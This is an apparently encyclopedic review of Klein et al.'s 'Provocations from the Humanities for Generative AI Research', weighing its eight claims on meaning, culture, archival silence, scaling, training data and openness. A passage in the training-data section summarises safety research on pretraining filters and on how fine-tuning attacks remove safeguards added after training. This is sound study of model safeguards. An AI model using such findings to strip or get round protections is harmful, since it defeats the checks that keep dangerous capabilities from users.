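# "Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research" (Klein et al., 2025)

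## Where the paper came from and what it set out to do

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) is a paper by Lauren Klein, Meredith Martin and six co-authors. It discusses the role the humanities (literary studies, history, philosophy and neighbouring fields) should play in research on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other media on request. The authors complain that AI researchers constantly make claims about language and culture, largely without drawing on the disciplines that study them. The eight provocations are short claims, argued from humanities scholarship and meant to change how AI researchers work.

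Most of the authors combine a humanities field with computing. Klein is a professor of English and of quantitative methods at Emory University, and made a similar case in a talk, *Why AI Needs the Humanities* (2025). Martin is a scholar of English poetry at Princeton. André Brock studies Black digital culture at Georgia Tech, Jessica Marie Johnson is a historian of slavery at Johns Hopkins, and Lauren Tilton works on digital humanities and visual culture at the University of Richmond. Melanie Walsh studies literature and data at the University of Washington's Information School. Maria Antoniak, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and David Mimno, an information scientist at Cornell, both specialise in the computational analysis of text. The group says it has been at the forefront of computational humanities for nearly two decades, so the criticism comes from people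 who build and use computational tools.

Klein et al. posted the first version on 26 February 2025 and a revised version on 12 January 2026, which they label a draft with the final text still in preparation. The revision is aimed more directly at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main venue for research on the social effects of computing systems. It also adds a "next step" to each provocation, with practical advice for AI researchers. When Johnson announced the revision on her website, she linked it to the coming "conference season" and acknowledged that the provocations "still only scratch the surface".

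Much of the paper concerns large language models. Engineers train such a model on a very large collection of text, called the pretraining data. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Engineers then usually adjust the model further using people's judgements of its answers. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning processing power, and the largest models need data centres full of specialised chips. What a model can write therefore depends on whose texts it was trained on, and the expense of compute limits who can build one.

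The eight provocations, in the wording of the revised version, are:

1. Models make words, but people make meaning: sense depends on place, time and social relations as well as on words.
2. Generative AI requires an expanded definition of culture: nationality, language and religion do not exhaust the term.
3. Generative AI can never be representative: no amount of added data fills every gap in the historical record.
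4. Bigger models are not always better models: small models built for a purpose may serve knowledge better.
5. Not all training data is equivalent: the origin of a text matters, as well as its effect on performance.
6. Openness is not an easy fix: releasing a model or dataset leaves questions of consent and ownership standing.
7. Limited access to compute enables corporate capture: universities cannot afford to compete at the largest scale.
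8. AI universalism creates narrow human subjects: developers treat one picture of the human being as valid for everyone.

### The Big Data precedent

The paper takes its form from *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012) by danah boyd and Kate Crawford, which followed their symposium paper *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011). Companies and scholars had begun to analyse enormous quantities of social media posts, health records and other digital traces, and some enthusiasts thought that so much data would make theory unnecessary. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had written that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". In reply, boyd and Crawford pointed out that somebody always has to decide which attributes to count, clean the data and interpret the patterns. They defined Big Data as a technology, a way of analysing and a mythology, by which they meant the widespread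 belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge.

The six claims boyd and Crawford made were that Big Data changes what counts as knowledge, that claims that it is objective are misleading, that bigger data are not always better, that data lose meaning out of context, that access to data does not make using it ethical, and that unequal access divides researchers into the data-rich and the data-poor. They used Twitter to support the third claim. Most researchers could get only about a tenth or a hundredth of public posts, and Twitter did not make clear how it selected them. Some people had several accounts, some accounts were automated, and by the company's own figures 40 per cent of active users signed in just to read. A study of millions of tweets might therefore not describe any definable population. boyd and Crawford contrasted this with a study of a single vault inspector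 at a hydroelectric company, which widened the idea of "information practices" beyond white-collar offices.

Klein and colleagues borrow the form of short, arguable claims from Boyd and Crawford's older article, and their fourth provocation applies its point about bigger data to models. The fifth, sixth and seventh resemble its points about context, accessibility and access. Klein and colleagues support their claims differently, though. Boyd and Crawford called themselves social scientists and media studies scholars, and their best points depend on sampling, so a sceptic can check them by asking how Twitter drew its sample. Nobody can check a claim about what culture is in that way, because its strength depends on the interpretive scholarship behind it.

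In 2012, boyd and Crawford thought Big Data offered humanists a tempting new way to claim the status of a quantitative science. Klein and colleagues have almost the opposite worry, that computer scientists will take ideas from the humanities while the departments that produce those ideas lose their funding.

### What the authors mean by humanities research

Klein et al. describe humanities research as starting from a particular object, such as a poem, a photograph or a court record. A scholar interprets the object in the setting where people made and used it, and works towards a theory that may help with other objects. Their worked example is the dialect poetry that Claude McKay published in 1912.

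McKay later became a leading poet of the Harlem Renaissance, but in 1912 he was a young Jamaican who had served in the island's police. He published two books that year, *Songs of Jamaica* and *Constab Ballads*, both largely in Jamaican speech. Walter Jekyll, an English folklorist living in Jamaica, had urged him to write in dialect and supplied notes for readers who could not follow it. Standard English was the colony's language of schooling and advancement. A line in dialect may therefore reflect both pride in local speech and a white patron's taste for it, though a reader who doesn't know this history could take the spelling for local colour. A scholar can use this case to develop a broader claim, perhaps about how writers under colonial rule handle a language whose standards other people set, then test it on a second writer and revise it if it fails.

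In pretraining, by contrast, the same poems are a small piece of text like any other, and nothing connects them to Jekyll's notes or the police barracks unless another document in the collection does.

The definition fits literary study and history best. Rens Bod's *A New History of the Humanities*, which Klein and colleagues cite, traces a long line of humanists who looked for rules, including grammarians, theorists of musical harmony, and editors who reconstructed lost texts by comparing the errors in surviving copies. That side of the humanities is much closer to computing, and the contrast between the two research cultures is weaker there than the McKay example suggests.

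### Ignorance that somebody maintains

To explain why AI companies have done without this kind of research, even if it is useful, "Provocations from the Humanities" borrows an idea from Charles Mills (1951–2021), a Jamaican philosopher of race and politics. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills described an "epistemology of ignorance". Epistemology is ordinarily the study of how people come to know things. Mills asked how a society keeps its members from knowing things that are in plain view, with white supremacy as his case. He argued that the beneficiaries of slavery and colonial rule learned histories that left out the violence, and discounted the testimony of the people who had suffered it. This kind of ignorance has to be maintained, and it benefits those who have it because they can enjoy an arrangement without having to justify it.

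The paper applies Mills's idea to corporate AI research, where it treats the gap in expertise as a product of incentives. A company that never asks where its training texts came from avoids awkward questions about who owns them and whom they leave out. Klein and colleagues observe that developers rarely disclose the contents of pretraining data or why they chose particular sources. This looks like Mills's pattern, but it also looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. A firm may know what is in its data and keep quiet for fear of competitors and lawsuits. The problem would then be concealment, which calls for different remedies, such as disclosure rules more than hiring historians. Telling ignorance from concealment would take evidence from inside the companies about what their researchers know.

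### How far the humanities are missing

The thesis that AI research proceeds without the relevant disciplines can be partly tested by counting. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, sorted about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 by the fields in which their authors had previously published. They then trained a classifier to find sentences expressing ethical or social concerns in the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. In papers by teams that included a social scientist or humanist but no natural scientist, such sentences made up 20.9 per cent of the text on average, against 7.8 per cent for teams of computer scientists alone. Yet the first group's share of all such sentences fell from 25.7 per cent in 2014 to 3.8 per cent in 2024, while the share from computer scientists working alone rose from 49.0 to 71.2 per cent.

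This supports the thesis up to a point. The category counts political scientists and literary critics together, so there is no separate figure for the decline in the humanities, and the classifier cannot distinguish a considered sentence about fairness from one written out of duty. Markus and colleagues also suggest a milder explanation for part of the shift, that some computational social scientists may count as computer scientists because of their training and careers. Their collection also leaves out much corporate work, which is the target of the charge of maintained ignorance.

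Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, has also come to cite a narrower range of fields. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and Abdalla, 2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and measured how widely their citations spread across fields. Its index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value recorded, and fewer than 8 per cent of citations went to linguistics. The data end just before the boom in generative AI.

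A paper can cite work without building on it. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) collected 2,031 papers from the area where NLP meets social science and labelled the purpose of 950 citations in a sample of them. Researchers in this area build on little of what they cite, whether it comes from inside or outside their discipline. Of the 413 citations to work outside computer science and linguistics, 44 (about 11 per cent) supplied a basis for the citing paper's own ideas or methods, compared with 43 of the 537 citations within the discipline (8 per cent).

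The gap was wider for direct use of a cited tool or method, which accounted for 21 per cent of citations inside the discipline and 13 per cent outside it. Outside scholarship mostly contributed ideas and support for claims. Klein and colleagues also want subject experts to help develop the models.

### Philosophy as the exception

One humanities field, philosophy, does appear regularly at FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified 11.3 per cent of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, roughly 25 papers, as philosophy. Klein and colleagues treat philosophy as an exception that needs explaining, and their account of humanities research suggests an explanation. Philosophers often argue from general principles and test them on simplified cases, which suits a computer scientist looking for a definition of fairness to write as a formula. A reading of McKay's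 dialect doesn't provide such a definition. In the revised version, Klein and colleagues limit this criticism to analytic philosophy, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities that emphasizes explicit argument and precise concepts.

They had good reason to narrow it, because they draw on philosophers themselves. They take their account of ignorance from Mills, and the idea behind their closing argument about who controls humanities research, "elite capture", from Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University. They also appeal to feminist philosophers from the seventeenth century onwards for the point that knowledge is never complete.

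Even the narrower charge is awkward, because Mills did much of his work with analytic tools. In *The Racial Contract*, he takes the social contract, a standard device of political philosophy, and asks who the parties to it really were. He criticised fellow philosophers, largely in their own idiom, for theorising about ideal societies while leaving out actual oppression. If Mills is right, abstraction does harm only through what a theorist chooses to leave out.

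Subject matter may explain philosophy's presence more simply. Laufer and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the papers dealt with fairness, a topic for which philosophers have long-standing definitions and literary scholars do not. Their survey of people affiliated with the conference is even harder to reconcile with Klein and colleagues' explanation. Respondents gave philosophy, history and culture, grouped as one topic, comparatively low ratings for merit, impact and priority. One complained of a "lack of integration" with philosophers and blamed the technical nature of FAccT scholarship, which is odd if philosophy is included because it resembles technical work.

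The survey is weak evidence, with only 60 replies to 918 invitations, and Laufer and colleagues note that the low ratings may only mean that philosophers have better places to publish. Someone could check more directly by reading the 25 or so philosophy papers and counting how many are analytic in method, and how many of those leave out history.

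## Claims argued from theory: meaning, culture, representation and the human

Four of the eight provocations, on meaning, culture, representation and the human, rely mostly on humanities theory. Few measurements are relevant to them, so their strength depends largely on whether the theorists that Klein and colleagues cite support them.

### Meaning without an author

"Models make words, but people make meaning" takes up an argument that linguists began. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) noted that people in conversation share some common ground, intend to get something across, and keep a rough model of what the other person believes. Readers do much the same with a stranger's text. Bender and colleagues concluded that a language model's output has no communicative intent behind it, because the model trains on word forms alone, and that readers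 find the output coherent because they are used to finding coherence. On this account, readers' sense of having understood somebody is an illusion.

That argument concerned models trained only to predict text. Later training on people's judgements adds something like a listener, but whether this amounts to intent is still disputed.

Klein and colleagues accept the linguists' account for conversation, but they also want a theory of meaning that works without a speaker. They find one in *The Death of the Author* (1967), an essay by the French critic Roland Barthes. It opens with a sentence from a Balzac story about a castrato disguised as a woman. The sentence lists supposedly feminine traits, and Barthes asks whether the opinion is the hero's, Balzac's or popular wisdom. He thinks nobody can tell, and readers understand the sentence anyway. In his view, a writer only combines pieces of earlier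 writing, and the pieces come together in the reader.

On Barthes's theory, a model's output can have meaning, because meaning is only ever what readers make of a text. Bender and colleagues agree that the reader produces the apparent meaning of a model's output, but they call it an illusion.

Klein and colleagues go further and say that readers' expectations create the illusion that a model "knows" something. Barthes doesn't support this claim. He isn't writing about knowledge, and his theory removes the contrast they need between models and human writers, since his human writer also only recombines what others have written. If a text never reveals the mind behind it, fluent output isn't evidence either way about whether a model knows anything. Barthes does support the milder wording in the first version's introduction, "Language makes meaning in multiple ways".

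Whether models know things depends partly on what knowledge requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections good enough for useful predictions, while Goddu and colleagues hold that models know nothing in the human sense. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, that models may have something like an animal's reliable knowledge, without access to the reasons that justify it. Choosing between these views requires a definition of knowledge and evidence about how models behave when the question changes, and literary theory provides neither.

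Barthes is also an odd ally for the claim that *people* make meaning. His reader is "without history, without biography, without psychology", whereas Klein and colleagues think that meaning depends on place, time and social relations. Actual readers seem closer to Klein and colleagues' description. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) showed 126 Czech speakers stanzas by published poets and continuations of the same poems by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. Participants correctly guessed whether a stanza was by a human or AI 45.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. On a five-point scale, stanzas that they believed to be human averaged 2.4 for making sense, against 1.3 for stanzas that they attributed to AI. The stanzas that GPT-4.5 actually wrote scored higher than the poets' (2.1 against 1.7). Readers may have marked down what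 they took for machine verse, or guessed "machine" whenever a stanza made no sense to them, but in both cases they were still thinking about the author.

Some philosophers think that readers alone can't supply meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They think most people would judge that she said something false, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. They conclude that her intention determined which meaning the word had. A model has no such intention, they argue, so nothing determines what its "bat" means. Readers give the word an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as they might with a sentence that an ant traced in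 sand by chance. They can still learn from the output. Someone who asks whether any mammals fly, and gets an answer about bats, will sensibly think of the animal.

In practice this is close to the first provocation, since people supply the meaning in both accounts. The accounts differ on whether what people supply is real meaning, a question scholars of interpretation have not settled. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) contrasts Barthes with the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who holds that nobody can interpret a text without reference to an intention.

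A case that Bender and colleagues cite shows why intention is hard to give up. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police made meaning from the words in front of them, but they got it wrong because the man had meant something else. Klein and colleagues need a similar standard for their own example, in which a group called the Translation Lab used a commercial AI platform to translate an interview with the Senegalese film-maker Ousmane Sembène. The platform offered few terms in Twi and Wolof, and those it did offer strayed from the original French, which is possible only if the French already had a meaning. The example also shows one platform's poor coverage of two languages, which better data might fix, so it is weak evidence about the limits of models in principle.

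Klein and colleagues deny that theories like Barthes's lead to relativism, and say that these theories add to the sources of meaning. That reply is reasonable if intention still counts as one of those sources. The objections also don't undermine their advice that researchers study what a model's output reveals about the cultures it came from, rather than treat it as a record of what the model knows.

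### Reading poems with a machine

In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how access to AI interpretations of poems affects people's own readings. They recruited 400 people in the United States through a crowdwork site and gave each three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. For each poem, participants picked out a distinctive word, a line that revealed the poet's voice and an element of style, and explained what each contributed. A control group of 141 worked without AI, 115 saw one interpretation by GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), and 144 could look at three. Trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

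People who worked alone averaged 1.65, compared with 2.52 for those with one machine reading and 2.25 for those with three. One reading also made the poems more enjoyable, with the odds of a higher enjoyment rating 2.64 times those of people who worked alone. Three readings did not increase enjoyment, and they made people who had taken a humanities course at college less confident in their interpretations than similar people who had worked alone.

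Copying explains some of the improvement. When participants saw one reading, about 15 per cent of responses reproduced GPT-4o's text in full, and these averaged 3.56. Without them, the group's average falls to about 2.3, still well above the control group. The copiers enjoyed the poems less (4.96 out of 7, against 6.12 for people whose answers overlapped little with GPT-4o's), though people who disliked a poem may have been more inclined to copy. Participants said they had not used the AI in 54.8 per cent of cases with one reading and 47.0 per cent with three.

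The graders gave GPT-4o's interpretations an average score of 4.00. This is evidence against the first provocation if it means that only people can produce a good interpretation, at least when the people are paid volunteers with no special training. But the provocation may mean only that somebody has to read an interpretation and take it as one, which a grading exercise can't test.

### Two senses of culture

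Klein and colleagues draw on the Welsh critic Raymond Williams to separate two meanings of "culture": the way of life of a people or group, and the works and practices of intellectual and artistic activity, such as novels, films and songs. They think AI researchers usually mean only the first, and narrow it further to region, nationality, language, race or religion.

"Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research" criticizes work on "cultural alignment", which tries to make a model's output acceptable to users from different backgrounds. Researchers in this area improve the training data, train the model further on chosen examples, adjust the prompts, or write new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Suppose a benchmark asks a survey question about whether grown children should live near their parents, and scores a model by how closely its answers match the average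 in Jamaica. This method equates culture with a way of life, and a way of life with a nationality. The average also hides disagreements among Jamaicans. A model could get full marks and still "correct" Claude McKay's dialect poems into standard English. To detect this, the benchmark would need to include poems, and questions written by someone who knows why the spelling matters.

The distinction also affects how to think about training data. A newspaper archive is a product of people's way of life and also a set of works with its own genres and conventions. Klein and colleagues advise choosing data with both in mind. They praise Common Corpus, a collection from the French company Pleias that includes old newspapers, scholarly books and under-resourced languages. They also praise the Pile, a collection by the research group EleutherAI, for its attention to "scientific cultures". The second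 example is less convincing, because developers may add scientific papers simply to improve a model's answers to technical questions. Klein and colleagues also want scholars to study the models themselves as cultural objects, products of the technology industry at a particular time.

This one comes close to the topic of evaluation (how researchers test models and decide what counts as a good result), which is not itself one of the eight provocations.

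A broad definition of culture is difficult to use. If culture covers everything people do and make, a benchmark designer learns little about what to include. Nationality is a crude category, but it gives researchers definite groups to compare, and Klein and colleagues themselves rely on evidence that models perform badly for non-dominant cultures. The best answer is to test the two senses separately and keep the crude categories where they help. Researchers also have more help than the provocation implies, since Klein and colleagues concede that social scientists, especially anthropologists, increasingly take part in this work.

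In the first version, this section's heading was "AI requires an understanding of culture". The wording "an expanded definition of culture", already in that version's abstract, is better because researchers can change their definitions whether or not machines can understand anything.

### Letters that nobody wrote

In her lecture, Klein paired generated pictures of "Islamic art" with a question about what is collected from the Islamic world. An image generator can learn only from objects that somebody collected, photographed and labelled. The third provocation extends this point to all training data. Historians often see archival silence in what AI researchers treat as bias to correct. Archival silence means that people or events are missing from the archives because those in power did not record them or preserve the records.

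The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, whom Klein quotes, identified four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve material to build narratives, and decide which events were significant. For example, an archive of 1,000 letters from a plantation district might hold 950 by slaveholders and 50 by enslaved people. Few enslaved people could write, partly because several American states made it a crime to teach them, and slaveholding families were more likely to keep their papers and give them to libraries. Historians would then quote the letters they could find, and readers would come to think of the slaveholders' concerns as the history of the district.

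A developer might try to correct the imbalance by giving each of the 50 letters a weight of 19. Since 50 × 19 = 950, the two groups would then count equally. But this adds nothing from people who left no letters, and only gives more weight to the same 50 people. Survey statisticians calculate the effective sample size after such weighting by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here, that is 1,900² ÷ (950 × 1² + 50 × 19²) = 190, so the 1,000 weighted letters would estimate an average about as precisely as 190 equally weighted ones. Developers often weight training texts by repeating them, so a model would process the same 50 letters 19 times and might memorise their phrases.

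Scholars of slavery have developed other ways to work with a damaged record, and Klein and colleagues recommend several. Saidiya Hartman's "critical fabulation" adds narrative detail to sparse and often violent records to bring out the significance of lives they barely mention. Marisa Fuentes keeps closer to the documents and asks what might have happened, given what historians know. Jessica Marie Johnson, one of the paper's authors, uses the "null value", a database term for a missing value, as distinct from zero or a blank. If a ship's ledger lists "one woman" and nothing else, a database can have a separate row for her with null in the name field, so that she is counted without anyone inventing a name for her.

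Johnson wants to hold a place even for people whose stories nobody can recover. In a literal database, this requires outside evidence that they existed, because a null has to belong to a row. The letter archive has no row for someone who never wrote, so a researcher would have to create one from a plantation inventory or a census.

Klein and colleagues want similar methods used when building models. They suggest marking missing data, giving sparse material more emphasis, and asking whether those making these decisions know enough about the people the data describe. Critical fabulation is the riskiest method to transfer, because a historian can tell readers that she has imagined a scene, but a letter invented by a model could easily be mistaken for evidence.

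A statistician would object to the word "never", because a sample can represent a defined population on chosen variables. If the population is the 1,000 surviving letters, and 30 of 100 letters drawn at random mention illness, the true share in the archive very probably lies between about 21 and 39 per cent. The people who didn't write have no effect on this estimate. But if a researcher uses the letters to describe everyone in the district, weighting works only if the enslaved people who wrote resembled those who didn't in whatever the study measures. That is hard to believe here, because the conditions that kept people from writing would also have shaped what they had to say.

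The provocation is overstated as a claim about all data, but it is quite a strong criticism of general-purpose models, whose developers rarely define the population they have in mind. Some gaps in data can also be filled. Klein herself gives the example of María Salguero, who has mapped killings of women in Mexico since 2016 as "counterdata", meaning data collected to fill gaps left by those in power. The paper's recommendation to document and name the perspectives in a model doesn't depend on the word "never", because it would be good practice even for a dataset with no serious gaps.

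### The universal human

The eighth provocation begins with a historical argument from Charles Mills, the philosopher whose work Klein and colleagues also use in their account of maintained ignorance. Mills argues that modern Europe proclaimed equality while using race to decide who was fully human. On this view, the people who wrote the Enlightenment's rules had already left the enslaved out of "humanity", so slavery did not simply break those rules.

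Klein and colleagues also draw on Ramon Amaro, who writes about race and machine learning. A computer vision system reduces many images to a general pattern and judges new ones against it. Amaro objects that the system treats Black lives as if they had no connection to the history of racial categories, and that such research forces human attributes into "a single coherent image of species". Klein and colleagues extend this objection to language models, arguing that developers collect people's jokes, arguments and art as "content", train a model on it, and present a statistical product of particular people's words as universal knowledge. To them, the goal of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do every kind of intellectual work, looks like a new version of an old claim to speak for everyone, and they call current AI "deeply anti-human".

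The history of an idea can't show on its own that a present system continues an old exclusion. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly in the service of eugenics, and epidemiologists now use the same methods to find out whom a policy harms. Somebody has to examine the system itself, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did in *Gender Shades* (2018), which Klein and colleagues cite when they discuss bias. They tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A later audit found that the companies had reduced the errors. Amaro would still object, because he opposes sorting people in this way at all. He may be right, but as a moral judgement about classification, which accuracy figures can't confirm or refute.

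The paper's present-day example is Amazon, which uses algorithms to monitor its workers and speed up deliveries. This is a case of harsh management, which can be explained without a generative model or a theory of the universal human. The provocation also includes the causal claim that AI universalism "creates" narrow human subjects. Supporting that claim would require evidence about people, for instance on whether regular users of these systems come to describe themselves and others in fewer ways than before.

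Mills, too, only partly supports the paper's argument. He criticized a universalism that claimed to include all of humanity but excluded most of it, and in his later work he defended a liberalism without the racial exclusions. His position allows for a system that does serve everyone, so one could reply that developers should keep the general aim and include more people. Klein and colleagues could answer that developers chose the word "general" and should have to show whom it covers. History can help decide which groups to check first. The paper's own recommendation, that AI should become a "convivial" technology in the service of society and culture, gives developers much less guidance.

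## Claims that depend on measurements and cases: model size, data, openness and compute

Readers can check many of the claims in the provocations on model size, training data, openness and compute against experiments, costs and the outcomes of particular projects. Some of this evidence is newer than the paper.

### Model size

In the first version, Klein and colleagues wrote that more data, parameters and compute "no longer lead to more accurate output", and called the idea of artificial general intelligence a "fool's errand". In the revised version, they say only that greater scale "may not" help. They were right to soften the claim, because neither of the two studies they cited found that accuracy had stopped rising.

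*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which came from an open scientific collaboration. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and rearranged information such as a conference timetable. The researchers sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where the model declined or gave something other than an answer. Larger models and models adjusted with human feedback gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an early model would have given none.

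Accuracy and reliability can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 40, while a newer one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. Accuracy has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. But of the questions each model answered, the old one got 67 per cent right (40 of 60) and the newer one only 63 per cent (60 of 95).

Zhou and colleagues also found that the models still failed at easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, so users couldn't count on any range of simple questions to be free of errors. Size is only part of the explanation. The models adjusted with human feedback avoided questions less often than the unadjusted ones, and Zhou and colleagues partly blame developers who wanted models that were "never evasive".

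The other study, *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), grew out of a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often than small ones, which usually copied it. A model that makes such corrections would transcribe McKay's dialect poems poorly.

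A contest that rewards failures can't show how common they are, though. McKenzie and colleagues note that overall prediction improves steadily with scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks recovered once the models were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either levelled off or recovered at larger sizes.

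Researchers still find such cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, meaning that a larger share of their error came from inconsistency between attempts, though the effect depended on the task. These findings support the wording "may not" but give little support to "no longer".

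General-purpose models have meanwhile improved greatly. In July 2025, less than five months after the paper's first version appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal.

These results don't isolate the effect of size, because developers have also changed how they train models after pretraining and let them work longer on each problem. But the results make it hard to argue that progress had ended when the paper first appeared, and "fool's errand" looks overconfident.

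Klein and colleagues also make a philosophical argument that the relationship between growing understanding and complete knowledge is "asymptotic", meaning that understanding can keep approaching complete knowledge but never reach it. This is a fair objection to promises of a complete and universal intelligence. But it is no reason to expect larger models to stop improving, because they could keep improving without ever reaching complete knowledge.

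### Small models for scholarly work

Small models can be useful even if larger models keep improving. Klein and colleagues' best example is a project by Ted Underwood and collaborators at the University of Illinois, who set out to train a model from scratch on only nineteenth-century English writing, to run counterfactual experiments on the past. If a historian asks a general model how a reader in 1850 might have understood a novel, the answer may draw on Freud, two world wars and a century of criticism. Larger general models have usually been trained on even more of this later material. Leaving it out of the training data is the surest way to prevent this, although the model then has less text to learn from and lacks the perspectives missing from the nineteenth-century archive.

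The paper's other example is a research assistant for studying Irish migration, which the historian Giselle Gonzalez Garcia and the computer scientist Christian Weilbach made by customising a language model. This is a weaker argument against large models, because someone has to train a model before anyone can customise it.

A more recent project tests how well a specialised model can perform with less data. In *SHARE*, Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026) report that they are training two models, with about 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, only on material relevant to the social sciences and humanities. On their own test of predicting words in such texts, the models come close to Phi-4, a general-purpose Microsoft model trained on about 100 times as much text. The larger model had completed only 15 per cent of its training when they reported this result.

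The result is promising but narrow, since doing history involves much more than predicting the next word of a history article. Gonçalves and colleagues apply this skill in an interface that colours the words in a scholar's draft to which the model assigns a low probability, without writing any text itself. Such a word may be a typing error, a misused concept, a new idea, or the name of a scholar or country that the field has neglected. The writer has to decide which. This is close to what Klein and colleagues want when they ask developers to treat subject experts as collaborators in building models as well as writers of prompts.

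### Training data and its history

The claim that "Not all training data is equivalent" is partly a complaint about how developers talk about data. Klein and colleagues say that developers treat pretraining data as a uniform resource, like oil. They add that when developers do look at individual texts, they measure "quality" or "toxicity", both of which concern a text's effect on the model. The paper recommends asking where the text came from and who made it.

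Computer scientists already have a tool for some of this, the datasheet. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), modeling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Klein and colleagues want developers to write data essays, a form that the Post45 Data Collective and the Responsible Datasets in Context Project already use. A data essay covers similar ground at length, but also explains how history and power shaped the data. For the imaginary archive of 1,000 plantation letters, a datasheet might record that slaveholders wrote 950 of them, while a data essay would explain why, and which conclusions about the district the letters can't support.

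Klein and colleagues then make the experimentally testable claim that knowing more about training data can help developers avoid a "perpetual cycle" of later fixes, including guardrails, content moderation and training on human feedback.

The best support comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to keep potentially dangerous biological knowledge out of models that anyone can download and alter. They made a list of suspicious terms, picked out documents containing at least two of them, and in one version had a small classifier review some of those documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections.

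The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological text, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

Filtering works less well on behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that scores texts for harm on a five-level scale before a model trains on them. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which developers can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request needs no precise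 knowledge and can emerge even after filtering. If they are right, this weakens Klein and colleagues' claim, because human-feedback training and content moderation mostly deal with behaviour.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether removing discussion of AI from the training text helps when developers also add text about well-behaved AI, and found that the difference between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to unsafe behaviour even from completely safe text, and proposes inserting reflections on safety into the pretraining data. By contrast, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that filtering is still safer than relying on current safeguards added later, though it is hard to get right for knowledge with both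 good and bad uses. Developers can also do both. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a model released in November 2026, removed personal data and sexual content before pretraining, then trained a separate safety model and merged its behaviour into the final one.

So better knowledge of the data can replace some later fixes, mainly those meant to suppress particular facts. But none of these experiments tested a data essay. They used keyword lists and classifiers to select texts by their expected effect on the model, a habit that Klein and colleagues criticise. A historian or literary scholar might help most in deciding what a filter should remove. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering, and a "quality" filter trained on standard English could easily discard McKay's work.

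The argument about ownership is stronger and doesn't depend on an experiment. A developer who recorded the source of each text can find out whose permission to ask, but if nobody recorded a source, training the model on human feedback can't recover it.

### Openness, consent and ownership

"Open" can mean several things. Meta has released models that anyone can download but has said little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes much more about its OLMo models, but using them still takes expensive hardware. Klein and colleagues argue that openness also doesn't settle who should have access to cultural material and for what purpose. They want people to decide this case by case and to reconsider as circumstances change.

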